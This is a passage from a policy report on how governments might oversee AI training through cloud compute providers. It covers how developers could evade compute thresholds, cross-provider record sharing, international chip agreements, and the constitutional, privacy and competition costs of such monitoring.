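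Infrequent exchanges would still leave some evidence. If each site sent a two-terabyte model to another every 38 minutes, its outgoing traffic would average about 7 billion bits per second. Developers can compress what they send, so the real figure might be much lower. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that providers could monitor how much data a group of machines exchanges and with which addresses. It says this would be difficult unless providers share information, and that customers could probably disguise their traffic patterns.

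For now, splitting a training run over the internet looks like a bigger problem for low thresholds than for frontier ones. A frontier developer would more realistically train across a few large data centres joined by fast private links, and the companies that own such sites are easier to identify.

### Needing less compute

Splitting the work hides compute that a developer has used. Better algorithms reduce the compute the developer needs, so its provider may keep accurate records and still have nothing to report.

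Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The table shows how each rate would reduce the compute needed to match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

| Compute needed halves every | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
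| 5 months | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |

At the middle rate, a regulator would have to lower its threshold to an eighth of its original level within two years to keep covering models of the same ability. At $2 per chip per hour, the compute cost would fall from about $165 million to $21 million, and many more companies could afford it. These estimates are based on data from past language models, so they may not hold for the next few years or for every dangerous ability.

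Egan and Heim also expected more customers to exceed a fixed threshold each year, because the compute used in training was doubling every six to 12 months. A regulator that left the threshold unchanged would get more reports but also miss more models that would once have taken enough compute to be reported. One that kept lowering it would get far more reports. Regular reviews of the threshold help, but the regulator still has to decide whether to track the frontier or a fixed level of danger.

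Interconnected, a technology blog, argued in 2023 that compute changes too quickly to be a good target for regulation and that regulators should care more about who the customer is. A terrorist group's small workload might concern a government more than a reputable company's huge one. But the blog also proposed an automatic report whenever an unknown new customer began using AI chips, which would produce many reports about harmless start-ups. A list of banned customers also wouldn't stop a legitimate company from training a dangerous model. Regulators probably need to check both who customers are and how much compute they use, applying sanctions lists to customers of any size and reserving closer scrutiny for large users.

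### Compute outside the main training run

A threshold may also miss some compute because developers no longer use compute mainly for pre-training. xAI's chart at the launch of Grok 4 showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into pre-training, so a rule that counted only pre-training would have missed about half the total.

Reinforcement learning is also easier to divide between sites. The machines that generate a model's attempts at tasks can work independently for a while, then send the results to the machines that train it. In 2025 Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on machines around the world. The Olmo 3 project, described earlier, used about five times as much compute on inference as on training. If a provider hosted only the training part of a similar project, it would see about a sixth of the compute.

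Compute used for inference after release doesn't count toward the training total, even when it makes a model more capable. Heim and colleagues note that inference compute shows how many copies of a model are running and how fast, so a provider could use it to measure the scale of deployment. Inference compute would need its own threshold, a question Egan and Heim left for later work.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, allow the largest saving in compute because anyone who downloads one can skip pre-training. Suppose a developer used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a published model and a customer uses another 10^24 to specialise it. The customer's provider sees only about 2% of the compute behind the result. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than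 a third of the original compute, so this customer would not take them on.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were, on average, about three months behind the best models overall. Stopping one developer from training a dangerous model might therefore delay others' access to such a model by only a few months, if a developer elsewhere published a comparable one. The delay could still be useful. Heim and colleagues expect new abilities and their risks to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Early notice of those models gives governments time to prepare before similar models can be trained with less compute.

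### Where could a customer go?

Most of the largest AI clusters are in the United States. In early 2025, Epoch AI found that the country hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers and China about 15%, though the dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers. Egan and Heim cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run, though only some of them held AI chips. Europe had about a quarter of all data centres.

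Since then companies have announced very large projects elsewhere, including a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. But renting abroad doesn't necessarily free a customer from US rules, because most of the chips are American and the November 2026 rule limits what Chinese companies can rent. Officials can also add countries to the five that now need licences for advanced chips, according to National Law Review. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

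These controls depend on who the customer is. If Congress required reports on all large training runs in the United States, an American developer might rent a cluster in Abu Dhabi, and the November rule would not stop it. Congress could close this gap by applying the reporting duty to American developers and American-owned providers wherever they operate, but it would have to deal with conflicting foreign laws.

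Heim and colleagues want more research on how readily businesses would move abroad. That probably depends on what the rules demand. If the compute for a run costs $165 million and compliance costs $1 million, a developer would save less than 1% by leaving, and might lose more than that to higher chip prices abroad. A licence that delayed the run by three months would be a much stronger reason to leave. The developer could send its code and data to a rented cluster in hours or days, if a large enough one is available.

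Some governments may try to attract customers who want to escape regulation. Heim and colleagues compare these governments to Ireland, which used low corporate taxes to attract multinational companies. A country that doubts the risks of AI could advertise light regulation along with cheap electricity, but it would still need a chip supplier.

### Can Chinese chips replace American ones?

China is the main place where a developer could train a large model without American chips. The United States has repeatedly underestimated how well Chinese companies would adapt to its controls. According to CSIS, officials in 2022 didn't account for developers using large numbers of weaker chips, which was inefficient but worked. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor made with a 7-nanometre process (smaller numbers generally mean more advanced processes), although US controls were meant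 to stop Chinese factories from going below 14 or 16 nanometres.

Huawei's Ascend 910C AI accelerator performs roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 34% utilisation, about 48,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. If weaker software and more frequent breakdowns reduced utilisation to 20%, about 82,000 would be needed. That is only about 14% of the 572,000 accelerators that Huawei reportedly shipped in China in the first half of 2026, though the total may include slower models and Chinese companies need many of the chips for inference.

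Chinese developers can therefore probably train models above any threshold now in use, although they have far less compute overall than American developers. The US government may also allow China to buy more American chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the policy of selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would improve Chinese companies' ability to develop frontier models.

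Customers outside China would find Huawei's Ascend chips harder to use. Chinese companies want most of the supply, and US guidance from May 2025 warned that using the chips "risks violating" export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A Malaysian cloud company that bought them could get into trouble with the United States, which supplies its other chips. These obstacles protect American influence only while Huawei has few chips to spare.

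### Letting providers compare records

To catch a split run, somebody has to combine what the providers know. Egan and Heim want providers to do this themselves, despite the antitrust risk that competitors who know how much each other's customers buy could fix prices or divide the market.

Egan and Heim point to a precedent from 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that companies could share information about cybersecurity threats and that a properly designed scheme was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But a customer's compute usage is more commercially sensitive than the description of a computer virus, so providers would be unwise to rely on the 2014 statement alone. Egan and Heim ask for official guidance on compute and suggest that Congress could also protect the sharing by law.

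Providers could use a technique called private set intersection to limit what they reveal to each other. In one version, each provider scrambles its list of customers with a secret key and sends the list to the other, which scrambles it again with its own key. A customer on both lists ends up with the same code, whichever provider scrambled its name first. The two providers learn which customers they share but can't read the rest of each other's lists. They would need a further step to add up those customers' usage, and they would miss a customer that gave each of them a different company name.

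The comparison also has to include customers below the reporting threshold, since a split run can stay below it at every provider. If providers compared every customer that had used at least a tenth of the threshold, a developer could keep a reportable run out of the comparison only by splitting it among more than ten providers. This would restore the protection that Heim and colleagues wanted, even if the threshold is well below the frontier. But with a threshold of 10^25 operations, the comparison would include many ordinary businesses, because it would start at 10^24 operations, which about 380 H100s could perform in 90 days for $1.7 million.

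A government agency could add up the providers' figures instead. Providers would report them to the agency, much as banks report to the US Treasury, and competitors would learn nothing about one another. However, the agency would learn more about companies that had done nothing wrong.

### Measuring the rate as well as the total

Heim and colleagues also recommend that providers measure how fast a customer is computing, because a customer might start a run with one provider and continue it with another. Suppose a customer needs 38,000 H100s for 90 days to perform 10^26 operations and changes provider every 30 days. Each provider records only a third of the total, but sees from the first day that the customer has enough chips to reach the threshold within three months.

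A threshold based on rate would also flag customers who needed that many chips for a single day, so a provider should treat a flag as a reason to ask questions. The threshold doesn't help when several providers work on a run at the same time. Each provider sees a lower rate as well as a smaller total, so only their combined records would reveal the run.

### An international body and a chip club

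Information sharing within one country won't help if the customer uses providers in several countries. Egan and Heim propose an intergovernmental organisation for compute, modelled on banking's Financial Action Task Force, to help governments share information about risks and agree on what providers should check.

Banks put pressure on the countries that the task force lists, but compute providers couldn't do the same to a country with its own chips and data centres. Heim and colleagues also doubt that governments agree about AI as much as they do about organised crime. India, the UK and Japan were exploring ways to build more computing capacity of their own when Heim and colleagues wrote, which might make them less interested in common rules.

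Heim and colleagues borrow the idea of a "club" from Robert Trager and others. The United States and its allies would sell the most advanced chips only to countries that adopted agreed oversight of compute providers, which would give governments a stronger reason to take part. Egan and Heim would start with diplomacy and threaten to withhold chips only from countries that refused.

The United States has tried something similar with individual data centres. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let foreign operators apply for prior approval to receive advanced chips, in order to create "trusted ecosystems" for their use. The AI Diffusion Rule went further in January 2025. According to Mondaq, it divided approved operators into two groups, attached security conditions to both, and limited how many chips some could have in each country and where others could put their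 computing power.

That rule came closer to a chip club than anything before it, but it placed most of its conditions on operators, whereas Heim and colleagues want governments to adopt oversight. The US semiconductor trade association, SIA (2025), also opposed it, complaining that officials had written it without formally consulting the industry and rejecting the officials' claim that it would leave most AI technology unaffected. Chip makers lose sales under almost any limit, so their opposition was predictable. The lack of consultation is a more serious criticism, because Heim and colleagues think a club would need extensive international consultation to work.

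The government never enforced the rule, so nobody knows whether its conditions would have worked. But its short life shows that a club's offer may not last. A country might spend two years passing an oversight law in return for chips, only for a new American president to change the terms. A treaty or an act of Congress would make the offer more credible.

The club also depends on its members controlling the supply of good chips. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the club could damage the US chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners kept their lead. Each country that turned to Huawei for chips would reduce the pressure on the others.

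### What if rivals refuse to join?

China has the strongest reasons to refuse. It sees AI as a strategic technology, has its own chips and already faces US export controls, so the threat of losing access to American hardware is less of a deterrent. Chinese officials would also hesitate to give a US-led organisation information about their most advanced developers. One argument is that if China stayed out, oversight would slow Western companies while a rival built the same dangerous systems.

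Heim and colleagues reply that there is some basis for cooperation. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and agreed in 2024 to work together on AI risks. These agreements suggest that the two governments recognise some of the same dangers, but they are weak evidence that China would join a compute scheme, because neither required the countries to inspect each other's data centres. Each country could also monitor its own providers without sharing records with the other, and China already requires its cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

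A scheme without China would cover most of the world's AI computing power, since Chinese companies owned about 5% of it at the end of 2025. How much China's absence matters depends on what member countries require of their compute providers. Identity checks and usage records hardly slow a developer down, so a government can benefit from them whatever its rivals do. But pausing a frontier training run for a month gives a competitor in China a month to catch up, and a government that fears this may be unwilling to order a pause unless it expects China to do the same.

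## What would it cost in privacy, rights and competition?

Identity checks and usage records may not slow developers down, but they give a government information about companies that have broken no law. How intrusive this is depends largely on whether the provider has to supply metadata or content. Metadata includes who rented the chips, how many and for how long, while content is the customer's work itself, including code, training data, model weights and the questions people ask a finished model.

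### When does a provider's check become a government search?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant. The amendment restricts the government, not private companies acting for their own reasons. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines when a compute provider would count as the government's agent and so face the same restrictions.

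The nearest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online companies to report the images they find but not to search for them. Many search anyway, and several appeals courts have ruled that searching doesn't make them government agents. One court accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had an independent business purpose for searching. Lu thinks the US draft rule of 2024 would have passed the same test, because it required providers to report training runs they knew about but not to search for them.

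A law that made providers examine customers' training data would probably fail that test. The leading providers show no public sign of doing this now, so if they started just after a law required it, they could hardly claim to be doing it for their own reasons.

Even then, the customer can object only if it had a reasonable expectation of privacy in what the provider examined. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that expectation for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In the 1970s the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records and to the phone numbers a person dials. Lu concludes that the amount of compute a customer buys and its usage logs probably aren't protected either, since the provider records them for routine business.

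Lu argues that a customer who encrypts its files keeps a reasonable expectation of privacy in them, much as the owner of a locked briefcase does. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption creates no such expectation, partly because decoding a message is like translating a foreign language. The briefcase seems the better comparison, because anyone can learn a language but nobody can practically guess a good encryption key. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

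A provider might use its terms of service to get customers' consent to monitoring. US courts disagree about whether such terms are enough. One held that a Microsoft customer had agreed to have his files scanned when he accepted the company's terms. Another held that customers kept their privacy even though their internet company had reserved the right to access their emails. According to Lu, Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not state in any current policy that they will monitor content for the police.

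### What the Supreme Court decided in June 2026

Lu wrote before the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which further limited the third-party doctrine. Police investigating a robbery had used a warrant to make Google identify phones that were within 150 metres of a credit union around the time it was robbed. The justices held that this was a search, even though users had let Google record their locations. The majority compared the records to emails and documents that people reasonably regard as their own, wherever Google stores them.

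The comparison supports Lu's view of content, since a developer's code and weights on a rented server are much like those documents. It probably doesn't help with billing data, because the rulings on bank records and dialled numbers still stand, as WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) points out. The law firm, which filed a brief in the case supporting neither side, expects courts to protect material that customers treat as their own or that reveals their personal activities. A company's chip count fits neither description. The status of second-by-second logs is less certain, though a graph of a cluster's power draw doesn't reveal anyone's private life.

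The police in this case started with a crime and asked who was nearby. Investigators who find a dangerous model and ask which customers had enough compute to train it would be doing something similar. They could probably get names and totals without a warrant. If that produced 15 names, getting access to all 15 companies' files would be much harder, because most of those companies would be innocent. The Supreme Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the Google warrant was specific enough and had enough evidence behind it. Two justices would have ruled the warrant's later stages unlawful.

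### Can the government make a provider give an opinion or write code?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to ban it. Courts generally let the government require companies to disclose uncontroversial facts if this isn't too burdensome. Lu thinks customers' names, their payment details and the size of a training run would qualify. A duty to judge whether a model could help hackers, which the 2024 draft rule proposed, might not qualify, because the provider would have to give an opinion with little to base it on.

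Providers can't read a customer's encrypted data if only the customer has the key. A law that required them to read it would force them to write software that defeats their own security. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write such software so the FBI could unlock a shooter's iPhone. Apple challenged the order, but the FBI got into the phone another way, and the courts never settled whether Apple could be forced to comply.

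Lu argues that forced decryption would be unconstitutional. Courts treat some computer code as speech, and Lu sees a provider's encryption as part of its public promise of privacy, which a back door would contradict. This argument is the most doubtful part of the note. Other scholars reply that purely functional code isn't speech, and US phone companies have had to build wiretap access into their networks since 1994. Lu's stronger objection is that a general back door would expose every customer to catch a few, who could add their own encryption.

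Companies can also avoid holding the data. Google moved users' location histories onto their own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. Confidential computing similarly lets a compute provider avoid having access to its customers' content.

The table summarises how US law probably treats each kind of demand.

| What the government wants | Example | Fourth Amendment | First Amendment |
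|---|---|---|---|
| Account records | Name, payments, chips rented | Probably no protection | Government can probably require them |
| Usage totals | 3 × 10^25 operations between March and June | Probably no protection | Government can probably require them |
| Detailed telemetry | Power draw and network traffic every second | Probably no protection, but less certain | Depends on the burden |
| An assessment | Whether a model could help hackers | Depends on what the provider must examine | Doubtful |
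| Content | Code, training data, weights | Probably protected, especially if encrypted | Doubtful if the provider must write decryption software |

Most of what Heim and colleagues propose is in the first three rows, so it would probably survive these objections. Lu acknowledges that a regulator who receives less information can do less.

### Can metadata give away trade secrets?

Anthropic has said commercial reasons prevent it from publishing information about its compute. Rivals could estimate roughly how much a developer had spent from even a total, and they could learn much more from detailed telemetry.

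Take the cluster of 20,000 chips that performs 8 × 10^18 operations per second. Suppose its power readings show that each training step lasts six seconds and therefore takes 4.8 × 10^19 operations. At six operations per parameter for each token,

parameters × tokens per step = 4.8 × 10^19 ÷ 6 = 8 × 10^18.

A rival who assumes that the developer uses 10 million tokens per step would estimate that the model has about 800 billion parameters. Assuming 20 million tokens would give an estimate of 400 billion. With months of readings, the rival could also tell when training failed, when the developer changed its methods, and how much effort went into reinforcement learning.

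The provider can already collect much of this data, but the danger grows when it keeps the data for longer or sends it to others. The draft US rule would have made providers report a training run's expected compute, its start and end dates, information about the model, and the customer's security practices, including past breaches (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*). A government database showing which developers had weak security would be very useful to a thief. A monthly compute total and the result of a workload check would reveal far less and be enough for most of the checks described earlier.

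### Whose government gets the records?

A German company that rents an American provider's machines in Frankfurt is still within reach of US law. With a valid legal order, US authorities can use the CLOUD Act of 2018 to demand data that an American provider controls, even if the provider stores it abroad. The United States also has intelligence powers, which it used in 2022 to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, according to Heim and colleagues. Chinese providers are hardly safer, because China's intelligence law requires Chinese companies to assist its intelligence agencies if asked.

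The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries. Heim and colleagues note that the regulation protects individuals and generally does not cover information about companies. A company's chip count is therefore fairly easy to share, but a "know your customer" file is harder to share because it may contain directors' home addresses and passport numbers.

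The EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements that let companies send personal data to the United States, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. It found that neither adequately protected Europeans' privacy. A third agreement took effect in 2023, and privacy groups said they would challenge it too. Heim and colleagues expect similar disputes if US law makes providers report on European customers.

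Trade secrets are also a concern. A group of French AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron that the US reporting plans could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing other countries' AI development. Allison and Triolo suspect the warning partly reflected the influence of the French developer Mistral, but they think other allies probably share the concern.

They suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. American cloud companies would confirm only that a developer had given notice. This would suit Europe, because the AI Act already requires developers of the largest models to notify the European Commission. It would be less useful to customers in countries the US government doesn't trust. The US export rule of November 2026 takes the opposite approach by requiring suppliers to be ready to show US officials what they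 learn about how foreign data centres check their customers.

### Sovereign clouds

Some European customers are already looking for "sovereign" clouds, which are meant to keep their data and services under European control. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four contracts for such services, worth up to €180 million over six years, according to Berro and Ersen in *Europe's cloud sovereignty push gains ground, but US hyperscalers remain dominant*. The German company T-Systems, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says demand for its sovereign cloud has more than quadrupled since mid-2025. But providers admit that customers are slow to move and that few enquiries lead to sales.

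The Commission's contracts come to €30 million a year, enough to rent a 20,000-chip cluster for about a month at $2 per chip per hour. A government office can move its email to a European provider far more easily than an AI developer can replace an American supercomputer.

Ownership alone can worry a government. The Netherlands blocked the US company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, which supports the Dutch national login system, although there is no public evidence that US authorities had sought the system's data. Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus* reports that the Dutch government confirmed its decision in October 2026.

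The Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026, with four levels of sovereignty. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) claims that no US provider could legally meet the Act's standards because of the CLOUD Act. Even so, the standards would not necessarily shut out American technology. A joint venture between Google and the French company Thales already has France's certification for sensitive government work and a place in the €180 million programme.

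*Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* (Heiber, 2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Europe is excluding American firms from sensitive work. In November Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to counter foreign objections to the CLOUD Act. The Commission replied that its proposal balances sovereignty with openness to like-minded partners.

European customers' worries began with Donald Trump's return to office, cloud outages, and the International Criminal Court's temporary loss of access to Microsoft services, not with compute oversight. Oversight could add to those worries, especially if providers had to enforce US rules. Markus Noga, chief technology officer of the German cloud company IONOS, told Berro and Ersen that the real value of a sovereign cloud comes from "not being subject to a kill switch". A European customer would probably mind records kept under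 its own law much less than an American official's power to stop its work.

### Would the largest clouds gain?

Compliance has fixed costs, which a large company can bear more easily. Suppose a provider spends $1 million a year on lawyers, software and staff to check customers. A chip rented out all year at $2 an hour brings in about $17,500.

| Provider's H100s | Yearly revenue | Share spent on compliance |
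|---|---|---|
| 38,000, enough for 10^26 operations in 90 days | $666 million | 0.15% |
| 758, enough to exceed the November 2026 export threshold | $13.3 million | 7.5% |

The $1 million is only an assumption, though the Commerce Department did ask the industry in 2024 what its draft rule would cost.

Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition from a scheme limited to frontier AI, and the top row suggests they are right about paperwork. Classifying workloads could cost much more. A provider that used 30,000 chips for a week of test recordings would lose about $10 million in rent. A hyperscaler could absorb this, but it would be a serious expense for a provider with only 30,000 chips. Heim and colleagues want regulators to help make verification tools accessible to smaller providers, for example through open-source software. Regulators could also publish a shared set of test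 recordings, so that smaller providers don't have to depend on their largest competitors.

### How few is a few?

The usual reply to these objections, that oversight would affect only a handful of large companies, holds up well for the scheme Heim and colleagues propose but poorly for the rules governments have written. The 2024 draft would have required identity checks on every foreign customer, and the November 2026 rule can apply to a customer with 758 H100s and to that customer's own clients.

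A narrow scheme would also be under pressure to expand. If a scheme started at 10^26 operations, it would apply to training runs that use about $165 million of compute. The regulator might then cut the threshold to an eighth to keep up with better algorithms, and providers might compare records on everyone above a tenth of the new threshold to catch runs split between them. The scheme would then reach customers using about 480 H100s for 90 days, which costs about $2 million and is affordable for many ordinary companies.

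Counting corporate customers also understates how many people content inspection could affect. One chatbot company may store conversations with millions of users, and Lu notes that training data can include confidential health or financial information. Inspecting one customer's machines could therefore expose more people than checking every customer's bills.

### Safeguards

Lu recommends limiting which companies a scheme covers and what information the government can request, preferably to billing records and objective measures of compute. A law could list these records and forbid officials from informally demanding others. Providers could keep most of the listed records themselves and, as Heim and colleagues suggest, report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

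Officials who want a customer's content should need a warrant that names the customer and describes the files. The provider's staff should review an automatic alarm before anyone acts on it. US appeals courts disagree about whether officials may open a file without a warrant when only software has flagged it. Human review would also catch some false alarms.

Any limit on how long the provider keeps detailed telemetry should also apply to the government's copies. Requiring the provider to delete its data quickly would achieve little if an agency kept everything it received.

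Outside auditors should review how the agency's officials use the records. The agency would log every search, with the official's name and the reason, and publish how many customers it looked up and how many violations it found. The law should forbid officials from passing the information to a customer's competitors or using it in trade negotiations. The auditors could also report which records nobody had used, so that providers could stop collecting them.
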